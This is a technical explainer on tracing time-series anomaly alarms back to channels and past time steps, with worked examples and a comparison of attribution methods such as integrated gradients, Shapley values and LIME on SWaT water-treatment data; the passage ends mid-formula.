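# Explaining Which Channels and Past Observations Triggered a Time-Series Anomaly Alarm

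## What an anomaly detector computes and what an explanation must answer

Anomaly detection in time series means finding the moments when a system departs from its normal behaviour. Engineers use it on water plants, spacecraft, server farms and other systems that produce more readings than a person can watch. The data are usually multivariate, meaning that they record many quantities at once. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a channel as the time series of one variable. The water level in a tank is one channel, and the on/off state of a pump is another. A detector combines the recent readings of all the channels into a single number, the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Explaining the alarm means tracing the score back to the channels and moments that produced it.

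Much of the research on such explanations uses recordings from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a scaled-down but working plant in Singapore that filters about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (2017), Goh, Adepu and colleagues describe running the plant continuously for 11 days and logging 51 channels once a second. *DAICS* (2020) lists 25 of these channels as sensors, such as level and flow meters, and 26 as actuators, such as pumps and valves. The plant ran normally for the first seven days. During the last four, the team attacked it and logged when each attack began and ended and which sensors or actuators it hit. These logs serve as labels, so researchers can compare an explanation with the known time and place of an attack. Sources differ on the number of attacks. The dataset paper gives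 36, and the *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page from iTrust, the centre that runs the plant, gives 41. Fung, Zeng and Bauer use 32 in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024). Two papers that report results on SWaT may therefore not cover the same events.

### From a window of readings to an alarm

Attacks and serious faults are rare and may not resemble one another, so most learned detectors train only on data from normal operation. The detector learns a model of normal data, and its anomaly score measures how poorly the model's output matches the actual readings.

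A forecasting detector tries to predict what comes next. The version that Fung and colleagues built for SWaT works like this:

1. Take the last 50 readings of all 51 channels. This stretch of recent data is the window.
2. Let a neural network predict the next reading of every channel.
3. When the real reading arrives, subtract the prediction from it, channel by channel, and square the difference.
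4. Average the 51 squared errors. The average is the anomaly score.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

In symbols, with $x_{t,j}$ for the reading of channel $j$ at time $t$, $\hat{x}_{t,j}$ for its prediction, $d$ for the number of channels and $\tau$ for the threshold:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(x_{t,j}-\hat{x}_{t,j}\right)^2, \qquad \text{alarm if } s_t > \tau .$$

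A reconstruction detector uses a network, typically an autoencoder, that compresses the whole window through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild the window rather than predict new values. Because the middle layer is too small to hold everything, the network has to rely on the regularities of normal data, and it should do worse on data that lack them. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) states the assumption behind both reconstruction and prediction detectors, which is that anomalies are harder to rebuild or to predict than normal data. The reconstruction detector squares and averages its errors as before, but it has an error for every channel at every time step of the window.

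The threshold also has to come from normal data, because in practice nobody has labelled attacks to tune it on. Fung and colleagues hold back a fifth of the normal recording from training, score it, and set the threshold at the 99.95th percentile of those scores. At one reading a second, that leaves about 43 seconds a day above the threshold in a plant where nothing is wrong. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) uses the 95th percentile of the training scores, which would come to 72 minutes a day at the same reading rate.

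Averaging the errors across channels affects how an alarm should be explained. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each of the 51 channels normally has a squared error of 0.01. If one channel's squared error jumps to 9, the score rises to about 0.19. If ten channels drift a little and each has a squared error of 1, the score rises to about 0.20, slightly more than for the single large fault. *Prospective Multi-Graph Cohesion for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) instead takes the maximum, after rescaling each channel's error by its usual spread. Under that rule, the single large fault raises the score far more than the ten small drifts do. The correct account of what raised the score therefore depends on the scoring rule, even when the plant and the network's predictions are the same. The rule also affects detection. Garg and colleagues found that the same autoencoder's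 detection accuracy on SWaT ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.6 out of 1, depending on how its errors were turned into a score.

The onset is the time step at which the abnormal event begins, and the detection delay is the time from onset to the first alarm. In SWaT attack 10, the attackers raised the reading of a conductivity sensor, AIT-504. The sensor's own prediction error was too small to trigger one of Fung and colleagues' detectors. The detector raised its alarm more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had reacted. By then, a 50-second window contained no reading from before the attack.

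An anomaly score can also fall while the anomaly continues. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) applied a large pretrained forecaster to SWaT without further training. In the data plotted, the score spiked when the anomaly began and again when it ended, but stayed near zero in between. Once the window lay wholly inside the anomaly, the forecaster accurately predicted that the abnormal pattern would continue. A low score after an alarm is therefore poor evidence that the anomaly is over, although a detector with a fixed model of normal operation doesn't have this particular weakness.

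### Why a bare alarm is not enough

So far, the procedure only flags the plant as a whole, which leaves the operator with 51 channels to check. For *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) worked with the engineering company Paul Wurth on a blast furnace with over 100 sensors. The company regards an alarm as actionable only if it identifies the sensors driving the deviation. The furnace's cycles last several hours, and discovering a problem late wastes material and energy.

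An operator also has to decide whether to believe the alarm. Too many false alarms overwhelm operators and reduce their trust in monitoring, as *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) notes. Good test results offer only limited reassurance. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) ran 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real sodium test facility, with false alarms capped at 0.1%. On the simulator, the classical detectors reached a detection rate of 1.00 on six of seven disturbances. On the real facility, the rates dropped by different amounts for different detectors. A list of the channels behind a new alarm might give an operator a reason to take it seriously, but whether it does has to be tested empirically.

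### The attribution map

An attribution is a number that states how much one input contributed to the anomaly score. Mishra and colleagues set this out in general form. The detector is a function $f$ that takes a window of $w$ time steps and $d$ channels and returns a score. The explanation is a table $\Phi$ of the same shape, the attribution map, in which the entry $\Phi(\tau, j)$ gives the contribution of channel $j$ at step $\tau$ of the window. For a 50-step window on SWaT the map has 2,550 entries, which nobody wants to read during an emergency. So people add them up. Adding over time gives one number per channel,

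$$\phi_j = \sum_{\tau=1}^{w} \Phi(\tau, j),$$

and adding over channels gives one number per time step. Here is an invented map for three channels and four seconds:

| | 4 s ago | 3 s ago | 2 s ago | 1 s ago | Channel total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Pump state | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Outflow | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Time-step total | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

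The right-hand column puts the tank level on top. The bottom row shows contributions starting three seconds ago and growing, which is how Mishra and colleagues propose to locate the onset. Note that the largest time-step total belongs to the newest second, well after the trouble started, so "when did this begin?" and "which moment counted most?" can have different answers. Entries can also be negative, when a reading pulled the score down, and the outflow's total is small partly because a negative entry cancels a positive one. (Some attribution methods guarantee that the entries add up to a fixed quantity, such as the gap between this score and a normal one. Others guarantee nothing of the kind.)

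Raw-error ranking skips attribution and ranks the channels by the errors the detector has already computed, so it needs no extra computation. For a forecasting detector, it shows which of the newest readings differed from their predictions, but not why the network made those predictions. If the window contains a false tank level, the network may predict that a pump will stop. When the pump keeps running, the pump channel gets the large error, even though the tank reading was the false one. Reconstruction errors have a similar problem, although they form a table that looks like an attribution map. All the channels pass through the same narrow layer, so one bad channel can spoil the reconstruction of healthy ones.

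### Three questions about one alarm

One of the SWaT attacks shows that "explaining" an alarm can mean several things. Stage three of the plant has a feed tank with a level sensor, LIT-301. Goh and colleagues report that they falsely raised its reading to 1,100 mm between 12:08 and 12:15 one afternoon. The controller responded to the high reading as programmed, running the pump to send water to stage four. The real level fell below the low mark while the pump kept running. If this had continued long enough, the tank would have run dry and the pumps would have been damaged.

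Which channel raised the anomaly score is a question about the detector. In principle, one can test the tank level's effect by replacing its readings in the window with ordinary values, rerunning the detector and checking whether the score falls. The channel responsible might be the tank level sensor, LIT-301, but it might also be the downstream flow meter if the model's predictions were most wrong for that channel. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects what the detector computed, so even a false alarm can have a faithful explanation.

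Which channel behaved abnormally is a question about the plant's data. Here the answer is LIT-301, whose reading no longer matched the water level in the tank. The pump followed its program, and the flow rose as it normally does when a pump runs. An explanation that names the flow meter could therefore correctly describe what the detector responded to and still send a technician to the wrong instrument. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, measured how far the channels that drive a detector's score can differ from the abnormal ones. They tested 18 detectors on 215 recordings from a data-storage system with 171 channels, then took three of the strongest and ranked the channels by their contribution to the score. The rankings were barely distinguishable from random ones.

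Sometimes no single channel can be clearly identified as abnormal. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (Alves, Pinho and Gouveia, 2026) describes inter-metric anomalies, in which every channel looks normal by itself and only the relation between them has broken. For example, a running pump and a flow of zero are each normal, but together they indicate a problem, and blaming either one is close to arbitrary. Garg and colleagues judged that the public datasets they used, including SWaT, mostly contain the simpler kind of anomaly, where some channel departs from its own history. Explaining anomalies is therefore easier on these benchmarks than it would be in some real plants.

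The event began when somebody altered packets on the plant's network, which none of the 51 channels measures. A failing level transmitter could cause the same high reading, and the process data might look identical. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) acknowledges that the detectors it tried on SWaT could not tell a natural cause from a cyberattack, and *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) reports the same of most machine-learning techniques. The difference matters in practice because replacing a transmitter would not stop an intruder. Finding the cause takes evidence from elsewhere, such as network logs or a visual check of the tank.

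The terms used in the literature blur these distinctions. Garg and colleagues use "causes" for the channels that made the algorithm flag an anomaly, and add that they do not mean root causes. Mishra and colleagues put "root cause analysis" in their title but evaluate their method against lists of tampered sensors. This matters little on SWaT, where the tampered channel is also where the attacker intervened. In an ordinary fault, the root cause may be something no channel measures directly, such as a cracked pipe or a bad software update.

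### Scoring an explanation

The usual yardstick for a ranking of channels is top-k recall: the share of truly affected channels that appear among the k highest-ranked ones. If $S$ is the set of affected channels and $\hat{R}_k$ the top k of the ranking, then

$$R@k = \frac{|S \cap \hat{R}_k|}{|S|}.$$

If an attack hits two channels and the top five include one of them, top-5 recall is 0.5. A random ranking of SWaT's 51 channels has an average recall of about 0.06 for k = 3, 0.10 for k = 5 and 0.20 for k = 10, so a reported top-10 recall of 0.3 on SWaT is only about 0.1 above chance. Of the 36 attacks that Goh and colleagues list, 26 target a single point, so recall for most attacks is either 0 or 1.

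An explanation's measured accuracy depends heavily on which channels count as "truly affected". The SWaT labels include only the points the attackers manipulated, not the other channels those manipulations disturbed. Garg and colleagues think channel rankings did worse on SWaT than on some other datasets because the rankings also pick up channels that an event spreads to. For the tank attack, an explanation that ranked the flow meter and the pump at the top and LIT-301 twentieth would get a top-10 recall of zero, even if it described the detector's computation exactly.

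## Dividing an anomaly score among channels

A detector small enough to work by hand makes the methods easy to compare. This invented one watches two channels, A and B. In normal operation A stays steady and B is twice A, so the detector predicts both channels from A's previous reading and adds up the squared errors:

$$\hat{A}(t)=A(t-1),\qquad \hat{B}(t)=2A(t-1),$$

$$s(t)=\bigl(A(t)-A(t-1)\bigr)^2+\bigl(B(t)-2A(t-1)\bigr)^2 .$$

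Channel A reads 1 and channel B reads 2 until step 5, when an attacker falsifies A's reading to 3 and holds it there. The attacker does not alter B, which stays at 2.

| Step | A | B | Predicted A | Predicted B | Squared error on A | Squared error on B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

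The score then stays at 16 until the attack ends. With a threshold of 10, the alarm comes at step 6, when the falsified channel has no error.

### Raw-error ranking and its likelihood version

Raw-error ranking sorts the channels by their squared errors:

$$\phi_j=(x_{t,j}-\hat{x}_{t,j})^2 .$$

When the score is a sum of squared errors, the channels' squared errors add up to it exactly. When the score is an average, each squared error must first be divided by the number of channels. In the example, A ranks first at step 5 and B ranks first from step 6 on. B's error is real, since the detector predicted 6 and the sensor read 2, but the detector predicted 6 only because it had doubled a false reading of A.

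The way a detector represents a relation between channels can affect which channel shows the error. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, built three small autoencoders by hand for data in which $X_5 = X_1 + X_2$. The first rebuilds $X_5$ as $X_1 + X_2$, the second rebuilds $X_1$ as $X_5 - X_2$, and the third rebuilds $X_2$ as $X_5 - X_1$. All three reconstruct normal data perfectly. When they replaced only $X_5$ with a random value, the large error fell on $X_5$ in the first autoencoder, $X_1$ in the second and $X_2$ in the third.

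Errors can even spread to a channel unrelated to the faulty one. *Transformer-based Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Localization* (Shimillas, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two series that have zero correlation. A transformer reconstructs both well in normal conditions, but when anomalies appear in one series, its reconstruction of the healthy series also gets worse.

Plain squared errors also ignore how noisy each channel usually is. A variational autoencoder can correct for this, because it can output a probability distribution for each reading instead of a single value. Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024), in *TeVAE*, use such a network to monitor electric powertrains on a test bench. Part of its training objective is the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the actual readings are under the network's output. A detector can use the negative log-likelihood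 as its anomaly score. If the network outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each channel, and treats the channels as independent and normally distributed given its compressed representation $z$, the score splits into one term per channel:

$$-\log p(x_t\mid z)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left[\frac{(x_{t,j}-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}+\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma_j^2)\right].$$

Suppose two channels are each 0.5 away from their predicted means, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 1. Their squared errors are equal, but the first fraction in the formula is 12.5 for the steady channel and 0.125 for the noisy one. This rescaling makes channels comparable. It would not change the order in the example with channels A and B if they had the same spread, because the only error at step 6 is on B. OmniAnomaly, a detector that Shimillas and colleagues describe, combines a variational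 autoencoder with a recurrent network and ranks channels by their contributions to its score.

### Saliency maps

Finding what spoiled a prediction means working back from the score to the readings in the window. A saliency map does this with gradients. The gradient of the score with respect to a reading is the rate at which the score would change if that reading changed slightly. Neural-network software can compute the gradients for every reading in the window in one backward pass, the same operation that it uses for training. For the forecasting detector of the previous section, the chain rule gives

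$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_{\tau,k}}=-\frac{2}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_{t,j}-\hat{x}_{t,j})\,\frac{\partial \hat{x}_{t,j}}{\partial x_{\tau,k}} .$$

The raw errors are still in this formula, but each one now counts towards the readings that influenced the wrong prediction. A reading gets a large gradient if changing it would strongly change predictions that turned out badly. Fung and colleagues multiply the gradient by the reading itself to get the attribution:

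$$\Phi(\tau,k)=x_{\tau,k}\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_{\tau,k}} .$$

At step 6 of the example, the gradient with respect to A(5), the reading of A at step 5, is 16. Multiplying this gradient by the reading, which is 3, gives an attribution of 48. B(5) gets zero because the detector never uses B to predict anything. The map points to A, but the attribution of 48 is not a share of the anomaly score, which is 16. The attribution would also change if the engineers measured A from a different zero point.

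A gradient describes only what happens close to the observed reading, and a network's response can be flat there. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the saliency map assigns nothing to the function's only input. This failure is worrying for an alarm because anomalous readings are often extreme. SmoothGrad, a variant that Fung and colleagues also tried, averages the maps from 50 copies of the window with random noise added. Averaging steadies the map, but if the flat stretch is wide, all 50 copies may still lie on it.

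Another option is to combine the gradient with evidence that the channel itself looks odd. *An Interpretable Generative Framework for Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Financial Time Series* (2026) does this for market data, ranking a factor high if it departs from its normal behaviour and the detector's internal anomaly score is sensitive to it. In the two-channel example, this would favour A, because B still has its usual value.

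### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients to get past the flat stretches. The method starts from a window of reference values, moves in a straight line to the observed window, and accumulates the gradient along the way. With $x'$ for the reference values and $\alpha$ for the fraction of the distance covered, the attribution of channel $k$ at step $\tau$ is

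$$\mathrm{IG}_{\tau,k}=(x_{\tau,k}-x'_{\tau,k})\int_0^1\frac{\partial s\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{\tau,k}}\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions add up to $s(x)-s(x')$, the gap between the observed score and the reference score, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the attributions' total within 5% of the gap, and they advise checking the total each time and adding points if it is off. Fung and colleagues used 200 points.

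The step-6 score of the example depends on three readings: A(5), A(6) and B(6). Their observed values are 3, 3 and 2. Take the normal values 1, 1 and 2 as the reference. At fraction $\alpha$ of the way, both readings of A equal $1+2\alpha$ and B(6) is still 2. The three gradients along the path are then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A(5)}=-2\bigl(A(6)-A(5)\bigr)-4\bigl(B(6)-2A(5)\bigr)=16\alpha,$$

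$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A(6)}=2\bigl(A(6)-A(5)\bigr)=0,\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial B(6)}=2\bigl(B(6)-2A(5)\bigr)=-8\alpha .$$

Integrating each one and multiplying by the distance that the reading travelled gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_{A(5)}=(3-1)\int_0^1 16\alpha\,d\alpha=16,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_{A(6)}=(3-1)\cdot 0=0,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_{B(6)}=(2-2)\cdot(-4)=0 .$$

The total is 16, as completeness requires, because the reference score is 0. All of it goes to A at step 5.

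Raw-error ranking assigned the same 16 to B. Both calculations are correct, and both divide the whole score. Raw-error ranking shows which output the detector predicted badly, while input attribution shows which input caused the bad prediction. An operator who reads the raw-error list as a list of suspect instruments will send someone to check B, even though B is working properly.

The two methods sometimes agree. If the attacker had left A alone and falsified B(6) to 6, the step-6 score would again be 16, and both methods would assign all of it to B. They give different answers when the detector uses a false reading in its window to predict other channels.

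The calculation above also treats the newest readings, A(6) and B(6), as inputs that move along the path. Fung and colleagues take gradients with respect to the window alone, so the newest readings keep their observed values. With A(6) held at 3, A(5) gets 12 instead of 16. The path now starts at a score of 4, because A appears to jump from 1 to 3 between steps 5 and 6, and only the remaining 12 is attributed. At step 5, the window-only version would attribute nothing, because the false reading is the newest one and the window still holds normal values.

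Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have, and claimed that it was in certain senses the only method to satisfy them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to those claims, and they supply four new sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. The uniqueness claim is now better supported, but someone who doesn't accept the axioms still has no reason to prefer the method. The user must also choose the reference values. *TIMING* (2025) notes that zero is the typical choice for time series, and a later section shows how much that choice matters.

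### Shapley values

The replacement test described earlier for the tank level measures a channel's effect more directly. Mishra and colleagues run it with readings from several similar normal windows and average the results. With 51 channels and ten replacement windows, that takes 510 runs of the detector. In the two-channel example, replacing all of A's readings lowers the score from 16 to 0, so A gets 16.

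Replacing one reading at a time may give contributions that don't add up to the total. If A(5) goes back to 1 while A(6) stays at 3, the score falls from 16 to 4, so A(5) gets 12. If only A(6) goes back to 1, the score rises from 16 to 20, so A(6) gets −4. These contributions add up to 8, half of the 16 to be explained, because the effect of each reading depends on whether the other is already back to normal.

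Shapley values settle this by averaging over every order. They come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. Here the players are the readings. Start with reference values everywhere, switch in the observed readings one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the score:

| Order of switching | Change from A(5) | Change from A(6) |
|---|---|---|
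| A(5), then A(6) | +20 | −4 |
| A(6), then A(5) | +12 | +4 |
| Average | 16 | 0 |

B(6) already has its reference value, so switching it in changes nothing. The averages add up to 16 and match integrated gradients.

For whole channels, let $N$ be the set of all $d$ channels, and let $v(S)$ be the score when the channels in a subset $S$ keep their observed readings and the rest take reference values. The Shapley value of channel $j$ is

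$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the channels in $S$ come before $j$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized this formula for explaining machine-learning models under the name SHAP. They proved that it is the only additive attribution with these three properties. The attributions plus a base value add up to the model's output. A missing input gets zero. If a model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same, whatever the other inputs are, that input's attribution doesn't fall.

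Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same reference values. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, where both inputs have a reference value of 0 and the observed values are $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input all along the straight path from the reference values to the observed ones. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because the minimum stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues advocate integrated gradients but concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

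The exact formula requires too many detector runs to be practical for a real plant. It needs one run for each subset of channels, and 51 channels have $2^{51}$ subsets, or about two quadrillion. The usual remedy is to sample random orders of the channels and average over them. Each order takes about one run per channel, so 100 orders on SWaT would take roughly 5,100 runs. Treating each of the 2,550 entries of the attribution map as a separate player would raise that to about 255,000.

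Using fewer, larger players reduces the computation further. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) makes each player a group of related channels over a stretch of time. *TGTV* (2026), a detector for drone telemetry, divides the period into six segments and samples four of their 720 possible orders. Four is a very small sample, and a segment's attribution doesn't show which moment within the segment mattered.

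The calculation also feeds the detector mixtures of observed and reference readings that the plant could never produce, such as a running pump with no flow. SHAP's definition requires replacement values that fit the readings left in place, but Lundberg and Lee's practical approximations assume that the inputs are independent. When sensors are dependent, the result can be badly misleading. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) describes two-sensor cases in which a Shapley-based test almost always attributed a large enough anomaly to the healthy sensor.

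### Local linear surrogates: LIME and LEMNA

LIME, which Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers, explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour near a single input. For an anomaly score the procedure would be:

1. Make many altered copies of the window, each with a different random selection of readings replaced.
2. Run the detector on every copy and record the score.
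3. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original window.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which readings kept their observed values.
5. Use the coefficients of the linear model as attributions.

Let $z$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which readings a copy keeps, and let $g(z)$ be the linear model. LIME chooses $g$ by minimising

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl[s(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2+\Omega(g),$$

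where $s(z)$ is the detector's score for the copy, $\pi(z)$ is its weight, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small.

The two-channel example has four relevant copies. With reference values throughout, the score is 0. With only A(5) observed it is 20, with only A(6) observed it is 4, and with both observed it is 16. If all four copies have equal weight and there is no penalty, the best linear fit is

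$$g=2+16\,z_{A(5)}+0\,z_{A(6)} .$$

The coefficients agree with the Shapley values, but the fit gives the observed window a score of 18, while its real score is 16. A linear model cannot reproduce the interaction between the two readings, and LIME doesn't require the fit to be exact at the observed window.

Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make a linear fit return Shapley values. For $M$ players, the weight of a copy that keeps $|z|$ of them is

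$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)} .$$

The weight is infinite when a copy keeps none of the players or all of them, so the fit must be exact at both the reference window and the observed window. The result is Kernel SHAP, which, according to Lundberg and Lee, needs fewer model runs than sampling orders of the players to reach similar accuracy. Both LIME and Kernel SHAP normally use a random sample of copies, so explaining the same alarm twice can give different attributions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook.

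*LEMNA* (2018) starts from the same kind of altered copies but replaces LIME's single linear model with a blend of several:

$$g(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\Bigl(\beta_{k,0}+\sum_i\beta_{k,i}x_i\Bigr),\qquad \sum_{i\ge 2}\bigl|\beta_{k,i}-\beta_{k,i-1}\bigr|\le C .$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of linear model $k$ in the blend. Several linear models together can follow a curved response that one cannot. Expectation maximisation fits the blend by alternating between estimating which linear model suits each copy and refitting the models. The constraint on the right, called the fused lasso, limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring inputs can differ. This is suitable for successive readings of one sensor, which tend to matter together, but less suitable for two channels that are neighbours only because of the column order in the data file.

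### Explaining only the worst-predicted channel

The standard software for LIME and SHAP expects a model with one output, but a forecasting detector for SWaT has 51. Fung and colleagues followed earlier work and used a common shortcut, explaining only the detector's output for the channel with the largest error. They did the same with LEMNA.

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues developed a fuller version for autoencoders. They take the channels with the largest errors and use Kernel SHAP to explain each one's reconstructed value in terms of the other channels. An input contributes to the anomaly if it pushed the reconstruction away from the actual reading, and offsets the anomaly if it pushed the reconstruction closer.

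In their example from a prescription database, a 30-year-old with no recorded illness gets a large amount of painkillers, and the autoencoder reconstructs a much smaller amount. The patient's age, clean medical history and recent previous prescription lowered the reconstructed amount, so they contribute to the anomaly. A recent car accident raised it, which suggests that the prescription may be legitimate. A list of raw errors would have included only the drug amount, the days between prescription and purchase, and the doctor, without showing why the reconstructed amount was so low.

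However, this shortcut explains only the prediction, while the error is the difference between the prediction and the reading. At step 6 of the two-channel example, the worst channel is B, whose prediction rose from its normal 2 to 6. SHAP would correctly attribute the whole rise of 4 to A(5). At step 5 the worst channel is A, but its prediction is 1, its normal value. No input has changed the prediction, so every attribution is zero even though A's reading is false. The raw error is needed to identify A, which is why Antwarg and colleagues present the badly reconstructed channel together with the inputs that explain it.

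The shortcut also ignores the errors on all the other channels. When ten SWaT channels drift a little at once, as in the earlier example, the worst of them accounts for less than a tenth of the total error. Explaining more channels leaves out less of the error but takes more computation. *Additive Explanations for Anomalies Detected from Multivariate Temporal Data* (Giurgiu and Schumann, 2019) explains as many channels as it takes to cover 85% of the error. On a data-storage system with 798 channels, that meant between 20 and 95 channels per anomaly, each with its own SHAP calculation. The method also averages each channel over time before running Kernel SHAP, so the explanation doesn't show which moments mattered.

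LIME and SHAP can be used without the shortcut, because the anomaly score is a single output. *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model* (2021) applies SHAP directly to the total reconstruction error of a detector for computer-network attacks. For one attack, the error was 0.73 against a base value of 0.025, and SHAP divides the difference among the inputs. Antwarg and colleagues also tried this, by adding a layer to the autoencoder that sums the errors. The inputs with the highest SHAP values usually also had the highest errors. They went back to explaining channels separately because that shows which inputs affected which errors. For a forecasting detector, explaining the total can be useful because, as in the two-channel example, the input with the highest attribution can have no error of its own.

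### Access and running time

The methods need different levels of access to the detector. Saliency maps and integrated gradients need a differentiable model and access to its internals, which Fung and colleagues assume the plant's operator has. Shapley sampling, LIME and LEMNA only need to run the detector on altered windows, so they would also work on a closed commercial product, as long as it returns a score and not just an alarm.

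| Method | Needs from the detector | Work per explanation | Attributions add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-error ranking | Error for each channel | None extra | The score, if it is a sum of errors |
| Saliency map | Gradients | One backward pass | No fixed quantity |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20–300 backward passes | Score minus reference score |
| Shapley values, sampled orders | Ability to rerun it | About one run per channel per order | Score minus reference score |
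| LIME | Ability to rerun it | One run per altered copy, plus a linear fit | No fixed quantity |
| LEMNA | Ability to rerun it | One run per altered copy, plus a slower fit | No fixed quantity |

A detector can process many altered windows at once, so running time doesn't depend only on the number of passes. According to the instructions for the code that Fung and colleagues published, explaining one SWaT attack with saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA, at 150 time steps from each of two starting points, takes roughly 20 minutes to two hours, depending on the computer. That is about 4 to 24 seconds per time step for the three methods together, which is acceptable after an alarm but too slow to keep up with a plant that produces new readings every second.

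## Tracing an alarm to particular past time steps

An operator who knows that the tank level set off an alarm may still need to know when its readings went wrong. A technician can then check which valve moved or who logged in to the network at that time. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give every time step an attribution score, but good scores are harder to get for time steps than for channels.

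Successive readings of one channel contain nearly the same information. A tank level logged once a second barely changes between readings, so a 50-second window holds about 50 copies of nearly the same value. Suppose another invented detector gives a window a score of 1 if it contains at least one false reading and 0 otherwise, and a window contains five false readings. Replacing any one of them with a normal value leaves the score at 1, so the replacement test assigns zero to all five. Shapley values assign 0.2 to each, because each is equally likely to come first in a random order. Neither method identifies the reading where the fault began.

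A reading's effect on the score can also be delayed. In the two-channel example, A's false reading at step 5 raised the score to 4 immediately and to 16 at step 6, triggering the alarm. If the delay is longer than the window, the false reading is no longer among the detector's inputs, and no attribution method can identify it.

A SWaT attribution map has 2,550 entries, so if a method reruns the detector once for each one, most of the effects it measures will be tiny.

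### FIT and WinIT

FIT (Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2020) scores a new reading by how much of the shift in the model's prediction it accounts for. According to *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), FIT treats some of the new readings as unknown, uses a generative model to fill in plausible values, and compares the resulting prediction with the one from the full data. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. An anomaly score isn't a probability distribution, but the original software also offers mean absolute deviation, which would suit a single score better.

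FIT credits a reading only for its immediate effect. It would credit A(5) with the rise from 0 to 4, but not with the jump to 16 one step later. WinIT, which Leung and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds up a reading's effects on several later predictions, so it would also credit A(5) with the jump.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) object in *DeltaSHAP* that FIT and WinIT report how much a reading mattered but not whether it pushed the prediction up or down, and that both methods are slow because they use generative models. In the *Delta-XAI* timings, FIT took 1.90 seconds per explanation and WinIT took 0.68, compared with 0.08 for integrated gradients.

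### TIMING: a different path for integrated gradients

When integrated gradients use a reference of zero, every window along the straight path is a scaled-down copy of the observed one. *TIMING* identifies two problems with this. First, all the readings shrink together, so the gradients never show what happens when one stretch of time stops matching the rest. Second, the scaled-down windows may be unlike anything in the training data, such as a window where a pump is half on, and a network's gradients there may mean little.

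TIMING therefore keeps random stretches of the window at their observed values while the remaining readings move. Let $M$ be a table with a 1 for each reading that moves and a 0 for each that stays, and let $\odot$ stand for entry-by-entry multiplication. With a reference of zero, the attribution is

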